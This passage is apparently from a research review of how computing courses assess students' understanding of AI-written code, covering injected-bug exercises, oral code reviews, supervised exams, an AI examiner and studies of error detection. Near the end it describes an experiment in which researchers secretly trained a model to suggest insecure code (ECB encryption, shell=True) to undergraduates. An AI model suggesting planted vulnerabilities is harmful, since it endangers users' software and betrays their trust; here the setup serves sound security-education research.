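The method of choosing problems is already hard to repeat. ChatGPT-4o was a reasonable model to test against in early 2025, but a model that can prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is unlikely to make a mistake like forgetting to sort the roller-coaster parts. A teacher would need much harder problems to get wrong answers from the strongest models, and most third-year students could not judge those answers. Some students might use weaker free tools, but then classmates would be grading answers of very different quality.

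The researchers discuss a way around this problem, which is to give every student the same AI-generated answer. An instructor could save a flawed answer from 2025 and use it for years, whatever the newest models can do. But the flaw would then be planted, like the bugs in Auckland, and a student could ask a newer model to find it.

### Security holes in students' own projects

When exercises plant bugs in unfamiliar code, students may not see what the code has to do with them. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, Frazier and Damevski (2026) put the bugs into programs that students had written themselves. Their system, InjectEd, uses GPT-4o-mini to add a security weakness, such as a missing check on user input, from a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration.

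The system's checks are meant to ensure that the altered program still runs and does its normal job. This makes the exercise more realistic than Auckland's in one respect, because a program with a security hole often passes all its ordinary tests. Students can't rely on a failed test to reveal the problem, so they have to think about what an attacker might do.

The researchers tried the system with 71 students in software engineering and database courses at an American university. The instructor listed relevant weaknesses, and the system injected three of them, chosen at random, into each of the two largest files of each student's final project. The instructor then picked the most plausible and instructive of the six results. Students randomly assigned to a control group got a textbook-style example of the same kind of weakness. Both groups then answered the same survey.

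Only one of the survey's twelve rating-scale questions showed a statistically significant difference. Students who saw their own code reported less confusion (1.93 out of 5, against 2.37), but with twelve questions, one such difference could easily be chance. Frazier and Damevski write that students with personalised examples consistently rated their learning slightly higher, but the reported averages for those students were slightly lower for understanding (4.27 against 4.40) and confidence (4.15 against 4.33).

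The written comments were more positive. Some students called the examples eye-opening, and one had not realised that their program was open to that type of bug. But the researchers did not test whether students could find or fix a vulnerability, so the study shows only that the method is practical and that students quite like it.

Injecting weaknesses into students' own projects also relies on students knowing their code. Many of the students in the study by Pinto and colleagues had not read most of the code their agents wrote, so a weakness injected into one of those projects might be no more familiar to them than a textbook example.

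### Testing claims about AI assistants

Students also need some idea of how often an AI tool is wrong so that they can judge how much checking its output needs. Accepting the output with less checking than that is overreliance. Companies' claims that their coding assistants make programmers more productive are not a reliable guide to the error rate, and students' own impressions may not be much better.

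*Harnessing Hype to Teach Empirical Thinking* (Wyrich, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) describes a seminar at Saarland University in Germany in which students ran small experiments on such claims. The seminar had 168 applicants for 18 places, compared with a median of 25 applicants for the department's other recent seminars. Thirteen students finished it.

In the first practical session, one group wrote a program with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and the other group wrote it without. The groups then swapped for a second program. On the first program, students with Copilot completed 50% of the subtasks and students without it completed 71%. On the second, students with Copilot completed 60% and students without it completed 13%. Yet for both programs, every student said that Copilot had made the task easier or would have done.

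There were too few students to conclude much about Copilot from either result. The session does show why a programmer's feeling that a tool helps is poor evidence, and the instructors used the data in class to discuss what they had measured and what questions it could answer. In another session, students had an hour to find and fix bugs injected into a larger project, and they could use AI.

Each student then designed an experiment lasting 25 to 30 minutes. One compared prompting styles to see which produced more correct code, and another tested whether AI tools help novices learn a new language. Students tried out their design on a classmate, revised it, and tried it again. Many made the tasks shorter or simpler, and a few changed the research question. They finished with a presentation and a 15-page paper, in which they had to acknowledge how little a study with two participants can establish.

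Ten students completed a survey afterwards. They mostly agreed that they were now more likely to evaluate an AI assistant's output critically (4.2 out of 5), and agreed more strongly that running their own study had helped them understand how empirical research works (4.7). These ratings are the students' opinions. The seminar also had nine instructors for 13 students, which few departments could afford for a required course. The exercise from the first session would be easier to copy, because it needs only two small programming tasks and a short questionnaire.

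### Planted and unplanted mistakes

There seems to be no experiment in which students practised on planted errors and then looked for errors that an AI had made by itself. The nearest evidence comes from the decimals experiment, where students who had corrected a fictional student's errors were also better, by 0.49 standard deviations, at judging whether their own test answers were right. Nobody had planted the mistakes in those answers. But the students were judging work on the topic they had just studied, where the same few misconceptions keep coming up, and AI-written programs can go wrong in many more ways.

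Practice on injected bugs should help with some of these. For example, starting a loop one position too late is a common mistake in real programs, whether people or AI write them, and a student who has seen it several times will probably learn to check where loops begin and end.

But many mistakes don't come from a wrong line. The median function, for example, went wrong because it had no step for lists of even length. The natural bugs in Auckland were often like this, because the student's prompt had left something out or described the wrong task. Only about half of students' first responses to these bugs succeeded. Better models will probably write fewer wrong lines, but they will still have to guess when a prompt leaves out something important.

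How often faults appear in the exercises also matters. A developer working with a current model may read many correct changes before meeting a faulty one. Exercises in which almost every program is broken can teach students how to search for a fault, but give them no practice in staying careful when faults are rare.

A teacher could get closer to real conditions by leaving a requirement out of the prompt. For example, the teacher could ask a strong model for the Rainfall program without mentioning that negative readings are invalid. The model would probably average all the readings, including the negative ones. The teacher would then give students the program and the full specification, and they would have to notice that the program doesn't exclude negative readings. This exercise doesn't rely on a weak model, so it should keep working as models improve.

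The teacher could mix these programs with correct ones, provide no tests, and not say which programs are faulty. The teacher could then measure both the detection rate (the share of faulty programs that students flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct programs that they flag). Both are necessary because a student who had learned from injected bugs to distrust every program would flag all the faulty programs and all the correct ones too.

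## How do courses now establish that a student understands submitted code?

If a teacher sets the Rainfall exercise as homework, a model can find the missing requirement as easily as the student can. One computing teacher asked students to hand in transcripts of their own evaluations of AI-written work, but the students had an AI produce the evaluations too. Akbar, Challen and colleagues (2026) report this case in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, drawing on a two-hour online workshop they ran on 28 July 2026.

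The nine organisers belong to a working group of SIGCSE, the computing education society that runs the Technical Symposium. Another 64 people attended. Most of those who gave their names teach at American colleges and universities, and the others work in Britain and Canada. Participants split into rooms to discuss seven strategies: open-ended tasks, projects too big to finish without AI, exercises in evaluating and fixing AI-written work, supervised assessment without AI, process evidence, new grading rubrics, and oral assessment. Oral assessment attracted slightly more interest at registration than any other strategy.

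The organisers wrote their account of the session from notes, not a recording. Attendance was voluntary, so teachers who see no need for change were probably missing. Hardly anyone brought data on results. The account is useful for learning what teachers have tried and what went wrong, but it can't show how common either is.

Teachers who no longer trust take-home programs can use four main kinds of evidence: open-ended projects, records of how students worked, supervised exams, and conversations about the code.

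### Open-ended projects

In an open-ended project, the teacher says what students must demonstrate and lets them decide what to build. Teachers use these projects to measure design and judgment, which they hope are harder to delegate than coding.

The largest example from the workshop was the final project in a systems programming course with 700 students. Each student had to build a program made of several processes (programs running side by side) that exchanged messages. Instead of grading the code, the instructor had students write a document explaining how their program met the requirements, how its parts communicated and how they had tested it. Students also recorded a demonstration video of less than five minutes. A script compiled every submission to catch programs that did not build.

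About half the class produced something slightly easier than a typical final assignment, and the other half met or exceeded the instructor's expectations. But grading took her an enormous amount of time, most of it spent working out how to coach teaching assistants (TAs) through an unfamiliar rubric. When she finally looked at the code, she saw immediately that it was poor and did not meet the specification, but she doubted that her TAs could see this without a lot of training.

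Failure rates on the course's in-person tests also rose. The instructor thought students had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning when they weren't", and didn't think they were cheating.

Most of the videos were genuine, and students had put some thought into them. But a student can give a sensible account of a design that the program doesn't follow, and a grader who relies only on the account won't notice. Students in an AI-assisted course also need to practise comparing a program with its specification, and here neither the students nor the graders seem to have done much of it.

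Another teacher at the workshop relied on the size of the project. Students in an advanced programming course rebuilt about half of a commercial system that had taken around a hundred programmers a year to build. The teacher had noticed that models did badly when a request involved two closely connected problems, so students had to break the work into parts before giving it to an AI. They spent ten minutes of every class negotiating over what to cut, and the teacher required whatever remained to work as a whole. Two teams kept working on the project the next semester for no credit.

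That design depends on a weakness in the models of the time. AI can now solve assignments that a cybersecurity instructor at the workshop had used seven or eight months earlier, when they required real problem-solving even with AI help. One facilitator guessed that an assignment designed to resist AI lasts about a semester. An assignment in which students decide what the program is for may last longer. In one course, for example, students receive a large amount of unstructured text, such as the CIA World Factbook, and have to choose what to compare and write their own tests, although they could have a model make those choices too.

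### Records of how the student worked

Process evidence includes AI chat logs, drafts, version history and written reflections. Teachers collect it to learn what they can no longer tell from the finished program, such as whether the student made the important decisions and tested the result.

The most specific proposal at the workshop was a three-part submission: the code, AI chat logs in which the student points out their own contributions, and a reflection recorded on video because video is harder to generate than text. The facilitator of that discussion had already tried video assignments and found students using AI to write the scripts.

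In the room on fairness, the teachers collected records like these but agreed that they did not grade them. One of them described a rubric that splits credit roughly in thirds and seems to give some weight to process, so the agreement may have been looser than it sounds. The teachers gave several reasons for not grading the records. Students leave out some AI use, or report only the uses that seem safe. Some don't count the AI-generated answers in search results as AI, and others declare no use because they don't want to write the details. An agent can also write a convincing account of a process that never happened. If a better tool writes a more convincing account, the grade depends partly on which subscription a student can afford.

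Version history is somewhat harder to fake. Teachers can set very small milestones and look for sudden large changes, which often mean that a student has pasted in generated code. But one of the Latin American teams in the study by Pinto and colleagues rewrote its history, and the researchers found the original only in GitHub's activity log. An agent can also save its work in small steps if the student asks it to.

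Software that claims to detect AI-generated work is no substitute. Teachers at the workshop who had tried it reported many false positives.

Reading the records also takes time in proportion to class size. The teachers who collect them still find them worthwhile, because they prompt students to think about how they work and help the teacher decide what to change next time.

### Supervised exams

MIT's Introduction to Algorithms now relies more on supervised exams, which measure what a student can do alone in a few hours. Exams counted for 95% of the grade in autumn 2025, up from 75% a year earlier, according to *Course 6 and 18 faculty members share mixed perspectives on AI*, a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Problem sets, which students do at home, fell from 25% to 5%.

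MIT's mathematics department now asks for in-person assessment in all undergraduate and introductory graduate classes. One geometry class that used to base its whole grade on problem sets now has an in-class midterm and a three-hour final. William Minicozzi, the associate department head, said that AI was "a big factor in this change, but not the only factor".

MIT has no single policy, however. Software Construction bans tools that generate code but still bases 45% of the grade on problem sets. In 6.1000, a beginners' Python course, problem sets count for 20% of the grade, and a third of that comes from a short conversation with staff about the student's code. The conversations count for less than 7% of the course grade.

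Exams in algorithms courses may not need to change much. In *AI-proofing a CS Course*, the blogger stephenjonany compared recent algorithms courses at five American universities and found that the content of their in-person exams seemed unchanged. The courses are fairly hands-off, in that students may get through the homework with AI but fail the exams if they learn nothing.

Exams take less staff time than interviews, though teachers at the workshop complained about marking handwritten ones. One teacher now has students type their answers on their own laptops in a supervised room, so that software can do some of the marking. The larger problem is that an exam can't assess extended design, teamwork or a long project. A student also probably couldn't review a large change to an unfamiliar program in the time available.

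Kästner worries more about practice. He usually has 100 to 170 students in Machine Learning in Production, his course at Carnegie Mellon, and lets them use AI for everything except exams. Research on teaching supports frequent low-stakes assignments with feedback over a few high-stakes exams. But low-stakes work is the easiest for students to give to a model, so AI pushes teachers towards exams.

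He has seen this in his own course, where he used to let students resubmit a limited number of assignments to regain lost points, so that they could learn from their mistakes. Some began to submit generated solutions without thinking about them and look only at the problems the grader found. Resubmitting now carries a 10% penalty. He has also seen groups in class give the discussion questions to a model. He still prefers to keep low-stakes work, even though some students will get through without learning much. When he was a student in Germany, his courses had mostly optional homework and one exam worth the whole grade, and he says 50% to 80% of students failed or dropped out.

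Richard Borcherds, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at Berkeley, now gives credit for handing in homework on time and no longer marks whether the answers are right, because marking them rewards students who use AI and penalises honest ones. *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that he calls this "not a very good system" but has no better one. The change removes the incentive to cheat, along with some of the feedback that makes practice useful.

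Teachers can also follow each assignment with a short supervised quiz on the same code. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (Chung, 2026) describes this approach in an autumn 2025 course on evolutionary computation and deep learning at Lawrence Technological University. Students could use AI for the programming, but each of the first five assignments counted for only 2% of the grade, while the closed-book quiz questions on it counted for 5%. The quizzes asked students to describe their algorithm in pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), fill in missing lines, explain a block of code or write down its output.

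Chung found almost no correlation between how much AI students said they had used and how well they did (0.105 for the total course score). He takes this as preliminary evidence that the quizzes reduced the risk of students leaving the thinking to AI. But the study had only 14 students, 13 of them graduate students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.6. It also had no group without quizzes for comparison. The students' opinions are a little more informative, with 93% saying that the quizzes motivated them to read and understand the code.

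### The failing grades at Berkeley

If students learn little from homework because AI does it, more of them will probably fail courses that still test them in person. This may be happening at Berkeley. Deng reports in the student newspaper, the *Daily Californian*, that 35.3% of students in CS 10 and 10.6% in CS 61A, both beginners' courses, received an F in spring 2026. The share did not exceed 10% in either course in spring 2024 or spring 2025. Under the department's guidelines, 7% of students in such courses should get a D or an F.

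The share in CS 10 rose to at least three and a half times its earlier level, but the share in CS 61A might have risen by less than a percentage point.

Instructors suggested three causes: more reliance on AI, weaker preparation in mathematics, and too few staff. There is independent evidence of weaker preparation. *UC students are increasingly failing introductory math courses* (Bendell, 2026) reports that the number of first-year students failing introductory mathematics across the University of California has doubled in five years. That period began before ChatGPT existed, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A gradual decline in preparation doesn't easily explain why failures in CS 10 jumped within a single year, but understaffing could, if students suddenly had fewer people to ask for help.

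Comparing homework marks with exam marks would help to separate these causes. If AI were mainly responsible, homework marks should have stayed steady while exam marks fell. If students were badly prepared or couldn't get help, both should have fallen, at least among students who did their own homework. The published figures cover only final grades, so they are consistent with what the instructor of Berkeley's 700-student course saw but don't confirm her explanation.

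### Weekly interviews at Utah State

An oral code review tests whether a student can explain and defend a particular program, and the examiner can follow up on a weak answer. In summer 2025, CSE 374, a course at the University of Washington, replaced its paper exams with homework and live code interviews that start from the student's submission.

The best-documented example is a 96-student CS1 course taught at Utah State University in autumn 2025, described in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026). Students could use AI however they liked on the weekly programming assignments, but they had to attend a 15-minute interview within 48 hours of each deadline, usually with one of 11 trained TAs. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment mark and the program for 30%. A student who missed the interview got zero for the whole assignment.

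The TAs followed a script. For each task in the assignment, it went roughly like this:

1. The TA spends half a minute greeting the student and finding the submission.
2. With the code hidden, the student takes a minute to explain what the problem was.
3. The code stays hidden for two more minutes while the student describes the solution in plain English. The TA also asks whether the student used AI and whether it helped.
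4. In the last three minutes, the TA runs the program on prepared test cases and the student explains the code.

Hiding the code during the interview is clever because it prevents students from getting by with reading lines aloud. The script also includes a question about what made the program difficult to test. But the course provides the test cases, so the interview doesn't measure whether the student could have chosen good ones.

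Fowles and colleagues compared the 2025 class with the autumn 2023 and 2024 classes, which had the same instructor and the same two supervised exams but banned AI. The 2025 class scored about 2% higher on the first exam than either earlier class. On the second, it scored 1.76% higher than the 2024 class and 0.15% lower than the 2023 class. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that scores did not change much, although Fowles and colleagues at one point present the 2% as a sign of better understanding.

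Students pasted in more code in 2025 than in 2024. A plug-in recorded their keystrokes in both years, and the share of characters that arrived in blocks of more than two at a time rose from 61.0% to 68.1%. The log doesn't show whether a block came from an AI or from somewhere else, but 61% is high for 2024, when the course banned AI, and Fowles and colleagues suspect that many students were already using it. The 2025 students still spent about as long on the assignments and typed about as much as the 2024 students. Fowles and colleagues think they were preparing for the interviews.

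Students who could use AI freely did no worse on exams than students who officially couldn't. That is encouraging, but the study can't show that the interviews were responsible. Students weren't randomly assigned to the new course. The course also gave up one of its three weekly classes to make time for interviews and became a flipped classroom, in which students watch lectures at home and do exercises in class. Flipped classrooms have small benefits on average, which might have hidden a small loss from using AI. The exams used multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions about Python and tracing what code does, so a student could lose some ability to write programs without losing marks.

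In the survey at the end, 90% of students said the reviews motivated them to understand their code, and 65% said the reviews helped them avoid relying too much on AI. Most spent less than 15 minutes preparing for each review.

### Free retries at Carnegie Mellon

Kästner's course uses conversations of the same length but gives them less weight. He has dropped all written reflections because he thinks students could give a model any description of a good answer. Each student now has a 15-minute meeting with a TA after every assignment. The meeting is worth 20% of the assignment and is graded pass or fail, and students who fail can try again without losing points. Kästner encourages his TAs to have fairly high standards, and quite a few students fail on the first attempt.

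The instructor publishes examples of the questions in advance. Students can ask an AI for an answer, but they may have to memorise it, and the TA then asks follow-up questions.

Neither he nor Utah State has a randomised comparison. Kästner wrote in September 2026 that Stanford's CS221, a course on artificial intelligence, was apparently testing the same kind of meeting in a controlled experiment that semester. Stanford does not appear to have published results yet. The trial may be a considerable change for the course. An earlier policy on its website let students use AI only as they would use a human collaborator, and banned them from having it check work they had written themselves.

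### What students can rehearse

Teachers at the workshop with experience of oral reviews said it was usually easy to recognise students who didn't know their code. In one course, students who had done the work answered within thirty seconds and knew where to look in the program. Others spent the full ten minutes on the first question, searching through their submission. Another teacher asked a student which key had produced the emoji in their code and got no answer.

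A well-prepared student's performance is harder to interpret, because some students study AI-written code carefully enough to explain it without being able to write it. One teacher felt that a student who had clearly used AI but could answer every question about the code should get a lower grade, but couldn't say why. Others replied that it depends on the course's rules, and that if the course allows AI, a student who understands the result deserves the credit.

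That is a reasonable answer for a course on checking AI-written code. But explaining working code takes a different skill from noticing errors, and a student could do well in every interview without seeing a faulty program. Teachers at the workshop recommended making students extend or change the program during the review. A teacher could go further and inject a bug, as the researchers at Auckland did, and ask the student to find it on the spot.

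Questions also leak from one student to the next. One teacher shares them in advance, reasoning that a memorised answer is easy to detect in conversation.

### How much staff time does oral review take?

Meeting with each student for 15 minutes takes 25 hours for 100 students and 175 hours for 700. The table assumes 12 assignments in a semester, as at Utah State.

| | 100 students | 700 students |
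|---|---|---|
| Conversations for one assignment | 25 hours | 175 hours |
| Conversations for 12 assignments | 300 hours | 2,100 hours |
| TAs needed if each interviews for five hours a week | 5 | 35 |
| One assignment, reviewing one student in five | 5 hours | 35 hours |

These figures leave out training, scheduling and delays. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites an introductory course in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute oral exams each. The exams took about 180 staff hours, 70% more than the roughly 105 hours of conversation. With the same overhead, one round of 15-minute reviews for 700 students would take about 300 hours.

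At Utah State, interviews took each of the 11 TAs a little over two hours a week. The course has since grown to more than 200 students with the same number of TAs, so each would now need at least four and a half hours a week. With 700 students and still 11 TAs, each would need 16. Kästner has about one TA for every 20 students, so each TA spends five hours on interviews per assignment, before any retries.

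Reviewing only some students each week, without saying who is next, takes less time. But if a teacher picks one student in five at random each time, about 7% of students will never be reviewed in 12 assignments, or nearly 50 people in a class of 700. The teacher could instead make sure everyone has a turn, but students who had already been reviewed would know they were safe for a while. Memari and Rudolph's spot checks of two to three minutes would take only 5 to 14 hours for a class of 700, but each check would be too short for even one task in Utah State's script.

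### An AI examiner at Bar-Ilan

Sarne and colleagues replaced the human examiner with an AI system at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The system gave 546 exams to 247 students in an operating systems course, covering three programming exercises. Students could use AI to write the code. They then went to an unattended room with recording equipment and typed answers to three questions in 16 minutes, in Hebrew or English.

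The system drafts possible topics from each assignment, and staff remove the unfair ones and any that students could answer from the instructions alone. During the exam, one model reads the student's code, asks about particular lines, and makes the next question harder or easier depending on the answer. A second model scores the quality of the code without access to the exam. A third scores the exam from its transcript, with access only to the code that the first model quoted. The final mark is 75% exam and 25% code quality.

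The models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average. That would be up to $137 for 100 students and $959 for 700, plus staff time and rooms.

The exam scores had almost no correlation with the code quality scores (−0.073) and a moderate one with students' grade averages (0.419). Nearly every program did well on the automated tests, so those tests barely distinguished between students. We would expect these results if AI had made everyone's code similarly good while students still differed in how well they understood it. But students with high grade averages probably also write clearer answers about code they don't know well, so the correlation with grade averages doesn't prove that the exam measured understanding of the submitted program.

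Sarne and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the scores with those of human examiners. Another AI oral exam they describe, at New York University's business school, gives some reason for concern, because the models graded more strictly than people did and gave differing grades until they could confer. At the July workshop, one teacher rejected AI examiners on principle, arguing that the value of grading lies in human judgment.

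### Are oral reviews fair?

At Utah State, 92 students said what they disliked, and the most common complaint, from 31 of them, was that some TAs were stricter than others. Thirteen complained about interviews that ran over, one of which lasted an hour and 20 minutes, and three about a rude TA. Fowles and colleagues think better training will fix this. Kästner instead lets students retry without losing points, so a strict TA only takes up more of their time. His solution is probably more reliable, but it uses more staff time. If one student in five needs a second meeting, a round of reviews for 700 students grows from 175 hours to 210. Other kinds of assessment can also be marked inconsistently. At Utah State, 81% of students agreed that their review grades reflected their understanding, a higher share than for quizzes or exams.

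Live questioning is also harder for students with anxiety, some students with disabilities, and students working in a second language, so a student may understand the code and still explain it badly. Kästner replies that written exams cause anxiety too, that formal accommodations exist for both, and that his course teaches students to talk about technical work. The last point is a good reply for an advanced engineering course but a weaker one for a beginners' course, unless the teacher has made explaining code one of its goals. Bar-Ilan's typed exam avoids part of the problem, since students can choose the language and revise an answer before sending it, and those entitled to extra time get 19 minutes. The system's separate judgment of whether the student seems to have written the code doesn't affect the grade, so a nervous student is less likely to look like a cheat.

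Fourteen Utah State students objected to how much the reviews counted, and especially to getting zero for an assignment after forgetting the interview. The course now lets those who miss the interview earn up to 30% of the assignment mark, and students have a few days on either side of the deadline to attend.

Teachers at the workshop had found live reviews impractical for distance courses spread across time zones. They also said that TAs in the UK aren't allowed to grade, so a British department could not copy Utah State's staffing.

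The remaining objection is that checking everyone treats honest students as suspects. One teacher who had moved work into class and individual meetings found that students saw her as the instructor who didn't trust them. Greenwood reports a Cornell survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities, in which 9% said they had used generative AI to cheat. People tend to under-report cheating, but most students interviewed have probably done nothing wrong. Checking everyone at least avoids singling out suspects, and the teacher can present the interview as part of the course.

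Some students have asked for such checks. Students from Stanford's COLLEGE 102 course proposed "understanding checks" in a winning policy memo that the university published. These are short in-person assessments in which, for example, a science student works through a problem with a TA. The students worried that grades depend mostly on take-home work, which can now be completed without learning the material. Stanford (2026) reports that students from the course discussed their ideas with the provost over lunch in May.

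## How well do students and new developers catch errors in AI-written code?

To measure how many faults a student would notice, a researcher has to show people a mixture of faulty and correct work and record what they flag. Oral reviews don't provide this measurement.

### Detection, false alarms and the share of faulty code

Suppose a developer reviews 100 changes that a coding agent wrote, and 10 of them are faulty. The developer has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The results are:

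| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Correct changes | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| All changes | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Only 6 of the 24 flags are right, so three-quarters of the follow-up work goes into code that was fine. Four faults still get through and make up about 5% of the accepted changes, so the review has roughly halved the share of faulty code.

The share of this developer's flags that are right depends on how many of the changes are faulty. If 50 of the 100 changes were faulty, the developer would raise 40 flags, and 30 would be right. If only one were faulty, the developer would raise about 20 flags, and quite possibly none would be right. A student who does well in an exercise like Auckland's, where almost every program was faulty, could therefore raise mostly false alarms when reviewing code at work.

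Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. The developer in the example makes the right decision about 78 changes, while somebody who accepted every change without looking would be right about 90 but catch no errors.

### What students say they check

In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, An and Wang (2026) surveyed data science students at Drexel University. At the start of term, the students felt able to use AI tools effectively and gave low ratings when asked whether they accepted output without review. An and Wang note that earlier research had found differences between how students say they use AI and how they actually use it.

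In *Observing Without Doing*, Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025) recorded such differences at the University of Southern California. They watched 14 undergraduates, most of them in their first year, think aloud and share their screens while writing three C++ programs: one to find the largest of several numbers, a countdown timer and a game of their own invention. The researchers recruited only students who already used AI for assignments and let them use any resource.

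Before the session, 43% of the students said they used a debugger, a tool that runs a program step by step so the programmer can see where it goes wrong. None of them used one during the tasks. Many also said they turned to AI after trying other methods, but in the recordings, most of them asked it for help immediately after an error message.

In the survey, students most often said they verified AI-written code by running and testing it, followed by reviewing it line by line. In the recorded sessions, 11 of the 14 students copied AI-written code directly into their programs. Eight spent time trying to understand generated code, averaging almost four minutes each, so some students did read the code. A survey alone couldn't have shown which students did so or how briefly, and the recordings don't show how many errors the students missed.

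### Running the code and seeing whether it looks right

Fredly, Odden and Zwickl (2026), in *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling*, interviewed 19 students at the University of Oslo in autumn 2024. Each student had recently finished a computational essay, a report that combines text, figures and working code, for a course in electromagnetism. The instructions encouraged them to use AI and to be critical of what it produced. Interviews are self-reports, but the students seemed candid, the researchers had read the essays, and seven groups shared their chat logs.

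Most students checked a program by running it and comparing the result with known values or with their intuition. Every student who generated code inspected it in some way, most commonly by glancing over it to see whether it "looked right", looking for the parts they expected to find without following the logic closely. The students who did read closely were the ones who generated little code.

Glancing over a program is a sensible check when the student knows what it should contain, and several students said they kept their requests small for that reason. Glancing works badly for physics errors, because a program with a wrong assumption can still run and draw a plausible graph. One student, Vegard, kept asking ChatGPT why his model of a fusion reactor didn't work. The model was missing a type of field, which he could have found on Wikipedia. Another, George, had AI translate C++ code into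 Python, but the code used mathematics he didn't know, so he "just had to trust that the AI did it correct there".

Twelve of the 19 took shortcuts in debugging, such as pasting in a program and asking the AI to fix it. Only one described using explicit tests, which he had ChatGPT write. He also left much of the modelling to AI and got incorrect results and code he couldn't explain.

### What beginners see when they read AI-written code

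The best-known early study of beginners is *The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), which is now dated because it used early versions of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 21 students in a first programming course as they wrote a C++ program to decide whether a list contained more positive or more negative numbers. Twenty students finished within the 35-minute limit, taking 17 minutes on average.

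The students differed greatly, even though their programs worked. Some used AI to write code they already had in mind, and ignored suggestions that were wrong or unhelpful. Others struggled throughout but thought they had done better than they had, which Prather and colleagues call an "illusion of competence". Students with lower grades ran into more of the difficulties that the tools created, such as misleading suggestions (correlation −0.50).

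These students' professor had used Copilot and ChatGPT in class from the first day and often discussed answers that were misleading or wrong. The study covered only 21 students from one small university, so it can't show whether those discussions helped, but they clearly didn't help everyone.

That experiment did not count the errors students caught. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer by testing whether students could work out what AI-written code does. The 32 participants, at Northeastern University, had finished one introductory course. For each of five problems, they read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read a function written by Code Llama, a model from 2023, and predicted what it would return for the same inputs. Half of the functions were faulty, and the researchers reminded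 students that the code might have bugs.

One problem was to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting. Given "dog", "cat", a correct function returns "god", "tac", while the faulty one returns "dog", "cat". A student who assumes the code is correct will predict "god", "tac" for both versions.

Students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs, and they did significantly worse when the program was faulty. Twenty-nine of the 32 students at least once gave the same wrong answer for a program that they had given for its description. Only three said they had made mistakes because they assumed the program worked, which is another reason to distrust self-reports.

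Part of the problem was that eighteen students met Python features they had never seen, such as the notation `word[::-1]` for reversing a word. The Tartu tests showed that current models also use features a course hasn't taught, so better models won't necessarily remove this obstacle.

Predicting a program's output is harder than noticing that something is wrong with it. Half the students (16) reported at least one program that they thought was faulty but whose output they couldn't predict, and 10 of them could say exactly where it departed from the description. The 32.5% therefore measures comprehension, and the students may have detected errors at a higher rate.

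Researchers are also starting to study how AI assistance affects the way people read code. *Beyond the Prompt*, an eye-tracking study of novices summarising code, found that it changed which parts of the code they looked at and how deeply they engaged with them.

### Insecure code that works

Security holes are hard to catch because ordinary tests often miss them. The standard early reference is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which reports a Stanford experiment with 47 participants, mostly undergraduates. They had up to two hours for tasks such as encrypting a string and adding a user's details to a database. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them an assistant based on the 2021 Codex model, and the other 14 worked without one.

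On four of the five tasks that the researchers analysed, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than people without it, and they were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant was far weaker than current ones, so the first result no longer shows how secure AI-written code is. The overconfidence is more likely to have lasted, because it concerns how people judge code that appears to work.

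A more recent experiment, *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025), tested 61 undergraduates in a security class, 51 of whom had already completed security coursework. In a survey beforehand, 31 said they distrusted the security of AI-written code and 11 said they trusted it.

The students then did two Python tasks with Bifröst, a system the researchers had built. It connected the students' code editor to a model the researchers had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. The students could reject or change any suggestion. The instructions described what each program had to do but didn't mention security.

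- The first task was to encrypt and decrypt data. The model suggested ECB mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so that patterns in the original remain visible.
- The second was to run a Linux command. The model suggested the setting `shell=True`, which can let an attacker who controls part of the command add another one.

Two static analysis tools checked the students' programs. In the first task, 58 of the 61 programs contained the planted weakness, and in the second, 60 did. Of the 31 students who had said they distrusted AI-written code, 28 submitted the insecure encryption anyway.

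All three students who avoided the weak mode came from the distrustful group, but only one of them did so by changing an insecure suggestion. That student was also the only one to remove `shell=True` in the second task. The other two had asked for a secure mode, so the model never gave them the weak one. Their knowledge helped them when they wrote their prompts, before there was any code to review.

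The experiment had no comparison group that used an ordinary model or worked without AI, so some students might have chosen ECB mode on their own. Nobody asked the students to look for security problems, so the experiment measured whether they thought of security unprompted. A class told to audit the code would probably have done better, but developers at work often get requests that don't mention security.

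Afterwards, each student received a report explaining the weaknesses in their code. Among the 21 whose answers the researchers could match, the share expressing distrust rose from 48% to 71%. Park and colleagues did not give the students another programming task, so they don't know whether the extra distrust led to safer code. The first survey suggests that distrust alone does little to make code safer.

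The researchers counted a program as insecure when static analysis flagged it, so students could have caught many more of the flaws by running the same tools before submitting. Teaching students to run such tools every time may be more useful than teaching them to be suspicious.

### Judging an analysis without reading the code

Many people who rely on AI-written programs will never read them. For example, a marketing manager may ask a chatbot to analyse sales data and see only an explanation, not the program the chatbot wrote and ran. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether such users can find flaws in the explanation.

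The participants were marketing and sales professionals with university degrees but no professional experience in programming or data science. Ten people took the first survey. Each judged eight analyses, written by a Llama model, of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company. Every analysis had at least one flaw. Participants saw a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes, and they had to restate its method in their own words. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

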